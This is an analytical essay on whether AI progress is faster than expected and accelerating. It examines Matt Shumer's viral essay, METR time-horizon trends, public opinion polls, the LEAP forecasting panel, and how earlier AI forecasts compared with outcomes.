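# Is AI progressing faster than people expect, and is it accelerating?

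## The claim that AI is moving faster than people realise

For at least twenty-five years, writers on technology have told the public that machines are improving faster than most people notice. The best-known recent example is "Something Big Is Happening", an essay of about 5,000 words that Matt Shumer, co-founder and chief executive of the artificial intelligence (AI) company OthersideAI, posted on the social network X in February 2026. @IT's *「今は嵐の前の静けさ」AI開発者が放つ警告* (2026), a Japanese summary of the essay, reports that the post had passed 80 million views by 13 February. That count came from X, whose figures are not always reliable, according to QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026), and it does not show how many people read the essay.

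### Shumer's argument

In *Something big is happening in AI*, shortened for Fortune, Shumer (2026) compares AI now to Covid in February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone who stockpiled toilet paper looked like a crank. About three weeks later, the world had changed. Shumer thinks AI is at the same stage, when warnings sound overblown, and expects something "much, much bigger than Covid". He bases his confidence on his own job, where he describes an app in plain English, leaves for four hours and comes back to a finished product.

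Shumer then addresses readers who tried ChatGPT in 2023 or early 2024 and found that it made things up. He grants that they were right at the time. But an AI model (the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT) soon falls behind the frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Shumer recommends GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and warns that the best choice changes every couple of months. Most people use free versions, which he estimates are more than a year behind what subscribers get. He compares judging AI by these versions to judging smartphones by a flip phone.

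The Fortune version leaves out the part with most of the numbers, but *Something Big Is Happening* (SeanZoR, 2026), a reader's paraphrase of the full text, keeps it. That part starts by listing what AI could do each year: in 2022 it could not do arithmetic reliably, in 2023 it passed the bar exam, and in 2024 it wrote working software. Such lists are vivid but hard to use, because there is no common scale for comparing the achievements. Researchers prefer a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets them compare models.

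However, once the best models score so high that a benchmark can no longer distinguish them, it is saturated, and researchers write a harder one. Understanding AI, a newsletter, cites Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions in subjects from chemistry to law. The best model scored 13.4% on it at its release in early 2025, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7%. Everyone agrees that this exam is harder than the one it replaced, but the two scores do not show how much harder. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, avoids this problem by measuring the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

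Shumer bases his case for speed on this measure. As paraphrased, he says that AI went from ten-minute tasks to tasks of nearly five hours within about a year, and that the length doubles about every seven months, perhaps now every four. He extrapolates to days of independent work within one year, weeks within two and month-long projects within three. His starting point looks too low, since Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), in the METR paper behind the trend, put the best models of March 2025 at around 50 minutes. To go from ten minutes to five hours in a year, the length would have to double about every two and a half months, much faster than either rate he quotes.

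The forecast is easy to check once two terms are defined. A quantity grows exponentially when each equal stretch of time multiplies it by the same factor, as with savings at fixed compound interest. The doubling time is how long such a quantity takes to double. With a doubling time of seven months, a year multiplies the quantity by about 3.3 (two to the power of 12/7). Five hours then become about 16 hours (two working days) after one year, 54 (rather more than a working week) after two, and 176 (about a working month) after three. So Shumer's forecast requires only that a steady trend continue, without speeding up. If the doubling time were four months, the same three years would lead to 2,560 hours, more than a working year.

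In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry's claims, objects that METR's criterion is success half the time on coding tasks. A five-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an AI system can be trusted with every five-hour job.

The remaining step in Shumer's argument is that AI models help to build new ones. In *AI is improving itself*, mickmel quotes the passage from the longer essay. Shumer argues that the companies taught AI to write code first because building AI takes a great deal of code, so a model that writes it well can help to make a better model, which writes it better still. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. As evidence he cites a statement by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that its GPT-5.3-Codex was "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI meant something fairly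 modest, that its staff had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Shumer also cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that a generation of AI able to build the next one on its own might be only a year or two away.

Shumer concludes from this that nothing people do on a computer is safe "in the medium term". He repeats Amodei's prediction that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he advises readers to save money, use the best models daily and rethink what they tell their children about careers. He was less certain after the essay spread. In a follow-up post, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI*, he wrote that a very weird new world may or may not be coming.

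### Three statements and a conclusion

"AI is moving faster than people realise" runs together three statements:

1. Progress is fast.
2. Progress is faster than people expected.
3. Progress is accelerating.

Supporting the first claim requires a measure of change over time and something to compare it with. The second requires a record of what specific people expected, preferably written down beforehand. (Shumer's reader with the flip phone is mistaken about what AI can do today, which is a different error from a bad forecast.) The third requires the rate of progress in at least two periods, on a stated scale. The scale matters because a steady exponential looks like acceleration when measured in hours, since each doubling adds more hours than the last, but its rate is constant when measured in doublings.

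Writers usually go on to conclude that large effects on society are near, but this does not follow from the three statements, even if all of them are true.

Suppose a typical railway crew lays five kilometres of track a month. One crew lays ten kilometres every month, as scheduled. Its progress is fast, but it is neither surprising nor accelerating. A second crew was scheduled to lay half a kilometre a month and steadily lays one, so it is slow but ahead of expectations. A third lays 100 metres in its first month, 200 in its second and 300 in its third, all according to plan. It is accelerating, but its progress is still slow and unsurprising. A fourth has laid one kilometre a month, on schedule, for ten years and is about to close the last gap between two cities. Its work will soon have large effects, even though its progress is not fast, faster than expected or accelerating.

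Shumer offers different evidence for each of these points. The METR trend bears on speed, and his remarks about free versions concern what people believe. His case for acceleration rests on the possible fall in the doubling time from seven months to four and on the account of models that build models. For the effect on jobs, he cites his own experience, a law firm's managing partner who uses AI for hours a day, and Amodei's prediction.

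His critics mostly don't dispute the first statement. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply in Fortune, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agree that AI can complete complex tasks at record speed, but call the essay's tone and its other conclusions irresponsible. Marcus calls the essay a "masterpiece of hype" but concedes that something has changed in the most recent systems. The newsletter businessai, in *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, accepts some of the facts but not the conclusions the essay draws from them. Despite the strong language, the disagreement is mainly about reliability and about what follows for everybody else.

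### Earlier versions of the claim

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave the claim its classic form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which contrasts an "intuitive linear" view of the future with a "historical exponential" one. He argues that the pace of change rises because each generation of technology supplies the tools for the next. People nonetheless expect the coming decades to bring change at the pace they have just lived through, because any short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. Kurzweil expected the twenty-first century to hold about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. That figure rests on a single assumption, that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, the first yields 20 years' worth of progress, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460.

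Kurzweil's best evidence is about computers. He plotted the computing speed that a thousand dollars would buy for 49 calculating machines of the twentieth century. Steady exponential growth would make a straight line on his chart, but the line curved upward. The doubling time had fallen from three years (1910 to 1950) to two (1950 to 1966) and then to one. This is evidence that growth itself sped up, but in the computing power a dollar buys, not in intelligence. His wider law rests on a list of turning points from the first cells to the World Wide Web, and the result depends on which events he chose. He reports no survey to support his claim about what people expect, only an argument from psychology and an anecdote about a fellow panellist, a Nobel laureate, who thought self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years off.

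The idea that machines might design better machines predates Kurzweil, who recounts that the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. *The artificial intelligence revolution* (2015), a long two-part essay by Tim Urban on his blog Wait But Why, combined Good's idea with Kurzweil's law for a general audience. Urban wrote on the blog that the post took three weeks because he could not believe what he was reading. He drew on other people's research rather than his own, and on analogies from history, such as a comparison of the last thirty years of change with the thirty before. He also argued that a system at human level might quickly improve itself far beyond that level.

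In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated the growth in the computing power that companies use to train models, added the gains from more efficient algorithms and from better tools around the models, and extended these trends to 2027. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by then, after which many automated researchers might make a decade of progress in a year. He also thought that only a few hundred people saw this coming. His trends in computing power are reasonably solid. The weakest part of his argument is the step from computing power to ability, which he made partly by comparing successive models to a preschooler and a clever secondary-school pupil.

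Amodei, who heads a company that builds AI systems, observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and called for outside evaluators inside the companies and coordination on the pace of development. Kurzweil offered a theory of history, which Urban popularised, whereas Amodei and Shumer report from inside the industry. Their reports are closer to the facts and harder for outsiders to check.

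### The comparison with Covid

Shumer's comparison with February 2020 makes one sound point, that exponential growth misleads people who look only at the present level. Suppose an outbreak of 100 cases doubles every three days. After three weeks there are 12,800 cases, and about four-fifths of the increase has come in the last week. Someone who dismissed the outbreak because 100 is a small number would have underestimated the danger. Kurzweil gives a similar example from computing. The internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years of the 1980s, and the public didn't notice. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same length of time, and the effect was conspicuous, though the network had quadrupled in both cases. Similarly, someone who formed a settled opinion after trying ChatGPT once in 2023 is relying on what it could do at that moment, and its abilities have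 changed since.

The comparison with Covid is weaker here because different things are growing. Infection counts measure effects directly, since each case is a person who may fall ill and infect others, whereas a time horizon measures what a model can do in a test and may double without changing how any office works. Pedro Pavón bases his objection on this difference in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*. He writes that Covid was fast, biological and "indifferent to human institutions", whereas AI reaches people through markets, regulation, procurement, liability rules and the inertia of organisations. A hospital that wants a model to read its scans needs a budget, a contract, perhaps a regulator's approval, agreement on who is liable if the model misses a tumour, and radiologists willing to change their habits. Any of these may take so long that newer models overtake the one the hospital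 chose.

The timescales also differ. Shumer says Covid took about three weeks, but he gives law, finance and medicine one to five years, which is 17 to 87 times as long.

Shumer anticipated the objection that adoption will be slow. He writes that the ability for massive disruption could arrive by the end of 2026 but will "take some time to ripple through the economy". He expects licensing, liability and institutional inertia to slow adoption in some industries, but says they "buy time" and are not "permanent shields". Other points strengthen his reply. Some uses need no institution's consent, because an employee can pay $20 a month and start tomorrow. Models are helping to build models inside a handful of companies that are eager to use them, so the objection hardly applies there. And Amodei treats slow political institutions as part of the danger, since governments that move slowly will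 also respond slowly.

Pavón's contrast is also a little too simple. Institutions made much of the change in March 2020, when governments closed schools and employers sent their staff home within days. They overcame their inertia quickly once the pressure was strong enough. The analogy doesn't show whether competition between firms can exert pressure comparable to that of an epidemic.

The reply therefore preserves the warning but weakens the comparison with Covid. February 2020 is frightening in hindsight because the virus did harm as it spread, whereas companies can put off adopting AI. Once Shumer allows for a delay between what models can do and what happens to jobs, the urgency of his warning depends on how long that delay lasts. A reader could accept everything he says about the models and still not know whether to start saving this year or in 2035.

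## What the public expects of AI

Testing whether most people underestimate AI requires a record of what they expected, and those expectations must concern outcomes that can be measured later. "No AI system will reliably do a day's programming before 2035" can be tested this way, but no event would prove "AI is overrated" wrong. Pollsters mostly ask whether people like AI, trust it or want it to slow down, and a person can have firm views on those questions without expecting any particular outcome.

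### Polls on the pace of AI

Most Americans think AI is advancing too fast. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly. Most of the rest were unsure. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% said "too fast". *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a figure of 64% from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published in October.

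People who say AI is developing "too fast" have at least noticed its speed, so their complaint is not a sign that they underestimate it. The respondents also seem to have government policy in mind. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in the October poll, eight in ten wanted the US government to make it a priority to protect workers and keep AI under human control.

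Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 US adults in March, addresses the question more directly. It found that 51% thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. The 51% may be too low, because respondents were recalling their expectations, and people tend to remember having foreseen whatever happened. Some respondents may also have said "faster than I expected" when they meant "faster than I would like". Women were more likely than men to say "faster" (56% against 45%) and to be very concerned about AI (44% against 32%). Democrats were likewise more likely than Republicans to give both answers.

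AI use has grown quickly over the same period. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew changed the wording of the question between the two surveys. About a quarter of adults used them daily. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in eleven months.

### Disliking AI and underestimating it

Americans say they know more about AI than they did in 2024, but they have not grown fonder of it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 70% call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024, while the share who believe it does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in one year. People can dislike a technology's effects and still think it is very powerful, so these figures don't prove that the public underestimates AI, as some writers suggest. In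 an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% called AI bad for society, and 33% saw a high risk that its growth would lead to human extinction. Those who see a high risk of extinction are not underestimating AI's power. The 79% of Americans who told Gallup that AI will reduce the number of US jobs within ten years also seem to expect it to have a substantial effect, although they did not say how many jobs would be lost.

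A few pollsters have asked how capable people think AI is, as distinct from whether they like it. YouGov (2026) found that 43% of Americans thought AI's reasoning was worse than a human's, 21% about the same and 17% better. Among adults under 45, 48% said it was about the same or better, compared with 31% of older adults. Low ratings of AI's ability don't seem to explain why people dislike it, because young adults are also more negative about its effects. In Gallup's data, 47% of those aged 18 to 29 said that AI does more harm than good, well above the national figure.

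Gallup's respondents still rated AI below people on every task they were asked about, from driving a car to giving medical advice. These ratings concern AI's present abilities, and some may be out of date. But there is no agreed test of "reasoning" or "medical advice" behind the question, so nobody can say how many respondents were wrong.

### The LEAP survey

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey in which participants give forecasts as numbers and dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey in detail. The panel began with 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in past forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts included highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists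 and technical staff at AI companies. Most of the 1,400 had been especially keen participants in earlier studies. The institute weighted the public's answers to match the US population, which corrects for age or education but not for an unusual interest in forecasting surveys.

LEAP's survey wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026 included two questions about time horizons on software tasks. METR calculates time horizons by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. LEAP's questions used a success rate of 80%, a stricter standard than 50%. When the survey opened, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours.

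The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that the public, experts and superforecasters hardly differ about the near future but differ a great deal about later years. The median member of the public expected the longest 80% horizon of any model to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, compared with 3.4 hours for the median expert and 3.5 for the median superforecaster. The median member of the public gave even odds that a model would manage eight-hour tasks by 2037, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2028 for the median superforecaster.

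On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year, so the typical member of the public underestimated AI on this question. It was also only 18 minutes below the experts' median forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

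The seven-year gap between 2030 and 2037 shows only that the public expects slower progress than experts do, and experts can be wrong. Experts also expect far less of AI than the heads of AI companies do. The institute defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in their own occupations, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and expected it in 2050 if that happens. If Amodei is right that AI may be building its own successors within a year or two, the experts have also underestimated how fast AI is progressing.

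Still, the public expected less than experts on more than one question. In the first waves, in 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked what share of US working hours would involve help from generative AI by 2030. The median expert said 18% and the median member of the public said 10%. Their median forecasts of the best score by 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, were 75% and 50% respectively.

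Experts have also revised their views more than the public has. The institute asked panellists in summer 2025 and again nine months later to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, but the public's by only 0.07. All three changes are small, but they suggest that nine months of news about AI influenced people who follow such news professionally more than everyone else.

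### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

The most quoted result from LEAP's 2025 report is also its least reliable. The report described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI by the end of 2030, and said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. But the survey had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match in 2030, not how likely each scenario was.

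In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal shows how an expert's best forecast of the panel's vote can differ from her own probability. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 30% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it wrongly if it does not. Her average forecast of the vote is then 0.3 × 90% plus 0.7 × 20%, or 41%. This is her best answer because the institute penalises the square of her error. If it penalised the size of the error instead, she should answer 20%, the more likely result. Few people would work this out during a long survey, and titotal thinks many simply gave their own probability. At least one superforecaster has admitted doing so.

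The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design by saying that researchers can score a forecast of a vote, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress has been. That is a fair reason for asking the question, but the answers still don't show what the experts themselves believed.

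Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the problem, also objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that respondents could not choose stagnation. Even the slow scenario has AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots loading dishwashers in some homes. With so much progress as the minimum, respondents may have taken it as the normal case and adjusted their other answers upwards. A co-author of the report replied that "best match" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached that level. This reply rather supports Bouchard, because if panellists disagree that much about what AI can do now, their choice of scenario mixes their view of the present with their forecast.

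Neither objection applies to the questions about time horizons, whose answers are in hours and years and can later be checked against METR's chart. titotal, too, says that the mistake does not invalidate the rest of the report.

### Why expectations might lag

Careless answers and misunderstood questions probably don't explain the gap. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group systematically expected more progress from AI than the other.

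A more popular explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by a constant factor. In *Misperception of exponential growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people a pollution index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to predict by intuition its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. Most people guessed far too low, many giving less than a tenth of the answer, and a mathematical background helped little.

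The bias also appears in decisions about money. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used American surveys in which interviewers asked people how much they would expect to repay in total if they bought $1,000 of furniture in twelve monthly instalments, and then what yearly interest rate this implied. Someone who answers $1,200 is likely to give the rate as 20%. The true rate is about 35%, because the buyer pays off the debt during the year and owes, on average, only a little over half of the $1,000. Nearly everyone guessed too low. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after the researchers adjusted for income and other differences, although this correlation doesn't show that the bias was the cause.

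Lammers, Crusius and Gast found this bias in three studies of Americans in late March 2020. Participants saw the growth in Covid cases as closer to a straight line than it was. Those told to avoid this error gave higher estimates and became more willing to support social distancing. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) found that people made smaller errors when they read about doubling times instead of growth rates. METR already reports its trend in doubling times.

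None of these experiments concerned AI, but LEAP's medians allow a rough check. Each group forecast how far the time horizon would rise between April and December 2026. One can extend that forecast linearly, adding the same number of hours per year, or exponentially, keeping the same doubling time.

| Group | Stated year for eight-hour tasks | Year if its 2026 forecast continues in a straight line | Year if its 2026 forecast continues exponentially |
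|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Public | 2037 | 2029 | 2027 |

Someone who mistook exponential growth for a straight line would give the answer in the third column, which is where the superforecasters' answer falls. The public's answer is eight years later than a straight line would give, so this bias can explain only a small part of its caution. These are medians from two separate questions, and no single respondent need have held both views. Taken at face value, though, they imply that the public expects progress to slow sharply after 2026 and that the experts expect a milder slowdown. Expecting a slowdown may be a mistake, but it is a different one from misreading an exponential curve, and most people have never seen METR's curve.

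Shumer's explanation is that people judge AI by old or free models. This is plausible, since half of American adults use no chatbot and many others may have formed their opinion years ago, but the evidence is indirect. Pew reports use of ChatGPT (44% of adults), Gemini (24%) and Claude (6%), but doesn't separate free versions from paid ones. In Quinnipiac's poll, 25% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI trusted its information most or almost all of the time, compared with 12% of those who knew hardly anything. Experience with better models may have raised their trust, or people who trust AI may read more about it. Testing Shumer's explanation would require giving a random half of a sample a subscription to a frontier model for a few months and comparing the two halves' forecasts.

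Ignorance of the present cannot fully explain the gap between the public's forecasts and the experts'. When LEAP asked about working hours, it showed respondents an estimate of the current share, and the public still expected much less growth than the experts did.

The remaining explanation is that AI's abilities are uneven. A model may write a working program and then get a simple fact about the user's home town wrong, and the user can more easily notice the mistake than judge the program. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who watched a statistical model make errors lost confidence in it faster than in a human forecaster who made the same errors, even when the model did better overall. This fits the explanation, but the models in the experiments were simple formulas.

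Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) tested beliefs about language models themselves in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They showed people how a model had answered one question and asked whether it would get another one right. People generalised in consistent ways, much as they would about a person, but sometimes expected too much of the model and sometimes too little. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because a good answer to one question led people to trust the model with another it could not answer.

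## How past forecasts compared with what happened

Experts and superforecasters have made written predictions about AI for about a decade, and enough of these can now be checked to test whether progress has been faster than expected. In 2021 and 2022, language models improved much faster than many forecasters had predicted. Since then, forecasters have overestimated some advances and underestimated others.

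### The surprises of 2021 and 2022

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four AI benchmarks over the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from contests for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports that the forecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%. They expected the best MATH score to rise from about 7% to about 13% and considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but it reached 50%.

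Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the forecasters did. Extending the trend would not have produced a better forecast, because MATH scores had risen very slowly as models grew. Forecasts for the other two benchmarks were closer. Models did slightly better than forecast at recognising what happens in videos (75.3% against 73.0%) and slightly worse at classifying images that someone had altered to mislead them (66.6% against 70.4%).

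The 50% on MATH came from Minerva, a Google model, and Google published the result on the day the question closed. Steinhardt (2023) gives the previous record as 7% in *AI forecasting two years in*. If Google had published a day later, the forecasters would have been too optimistic about 2022.

Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023 held up well. The result on MATH (69.6%) fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a lower score a 41% chance, and the result on MMLU (86.4%) fell at his 66th. Metaculus, a website that combines and scores its users' predictions, did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

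The best-known test from this period is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to four results in AI:

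| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (another language benchmark) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four, though perhaps partly because they had more recent information. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best score on MATH would exceed 55% in 2024. Steinhardt suspects that the experts already knew about Minerva when they answered.

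Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

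### What a surprising result can prove

A forecaster who gives an event a 2.3% chance has not ruled it out. Researchers often grade such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

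On the olympiad question, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts scored (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84. Both scores are very poor. By comparison, superforecasters averaged 0.081 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about world events (described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

Suppose that a superforecaster gives a 2.3% chance to each of fifty unrelated events and one of them happens. She should expect about one, since 50 × 0.023 is 1.15. She scores 0.95 on that event and 0.0005 on each of the other 49, for an average of 0.02. If she had guarded against surprises by answering 20% every time, she would have scored 0.64 on the event and 0.04 on each of the others, for an average of 0.05, which is more than twice as bad. Her one bad score is compatible with excellent judgement, and a critic who saw only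 that score would give her advice that made her forecasts worse.

All four of the tournament's results came out on the same side of the forecasts, though. They are not independent, because one advance in language models can raise all four scores at once, so the probability of all four lies between two extremes. If the results were independent, it would be the product of the separate probabilities, about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. If they were as closely linked as possible, it would equal the probability of the least likely result, which is 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. This is strong evidence that the superforecasters underestimated language models, but much weaker evidence that the experts did.

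The choice of questions also makes it more likely that scores will beat forecasts. People who organise forecasting contests tend to pick new benchmarks whose scores they expect to change. New benchmarks start with low scores, and a record score cannot fall. The forecasters who predicted 12.7% on MATH could have been too high by at most about six points, but too low by as many as 87. AI companies also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. This doesn't excuse forecasters who gave the wrong probabilities, but it does mean that a list of benchmark forecasts will contain more large underestimates than large overestimates, even if the forecasters are unbiased.

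Selective memory adds to the effect. People retell the olympiad story because it makes a good anecdote, but they rarely mention the tournament's many other questions about unlikely events that, as expected, didn't happen.

### Two surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies forecasts of AI, asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. Alexander later graded their median answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that six milestones had come earlier than expected and six later. *Planned Obsolescence* points out that language and programming advanced faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly. For example, they expected AI to beat the best human Angry Birds players by 2020, but it had not done so when Alexander wrote.

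Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. Alexander graded these answers within about a year and found that this time nine milestones had come earlier than expected and none later. No milestone could have been late by then, because the earliest median date for any of them was 2024, so the result doesn't prove that researchers had become far too cautious.

The evidence against the 2022 researchers' forecasts is stronger. They had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. ChatGPT reached five of them three months after the survey closed, and the researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years. Three others had already happened when Grace surveyed them. For example, a poker program had beaten a World Series champion in 2019, but the median researcher predicted that milestone for 2027. So the researchers, like the public, were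 partly wrong about what AI could already do.

Some of the respondents' expectations were also not very firm. In 2016 Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they could do the same in every occupation. The median answers were 2061 and 2138. Between the two surveys, which were six years apart, the median milestone moved three years further into the future. Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a distance in time that sounded reasonable ("hard, but not impossible") rather than a date. If he is right, saying that AI beat their expectations means little, because they hardly had any.

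### Forecasts for 2025

The website AI Digest surveyed a more committed group of 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results and described the respondents as fairly junior, worried about catastrophe and confident of rapid progress. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

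| Question about the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is the level of a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
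| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

People who expected very fast progress on benchmarks were roughly right, though their forecasts were much too low for Cybench and somewhat too high for SWE-bench Verified. The OSWorld result is hard to interpret because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

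The FrontierMath forecast was close to the actual result because it combined forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. In late 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a reported score of about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. That score was already higher than the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. Any claim that progress beat expectations should therefore give the date of those expectations, to the month if possible.

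Revenue was the largest miss. The survey put annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at $4.7 billion, relying on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is much too low, as revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained the answer 70% to 87% of the time on the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time on revenue.

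AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high. In mid-2025 AI Digest expected to leave this question unresolved because OpenAI had replaced its rating system, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes and the forecast as an underestimate.

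Forecasts made at the end of 2025 were again too low on at least one benchmark. In a LEAP survey of November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

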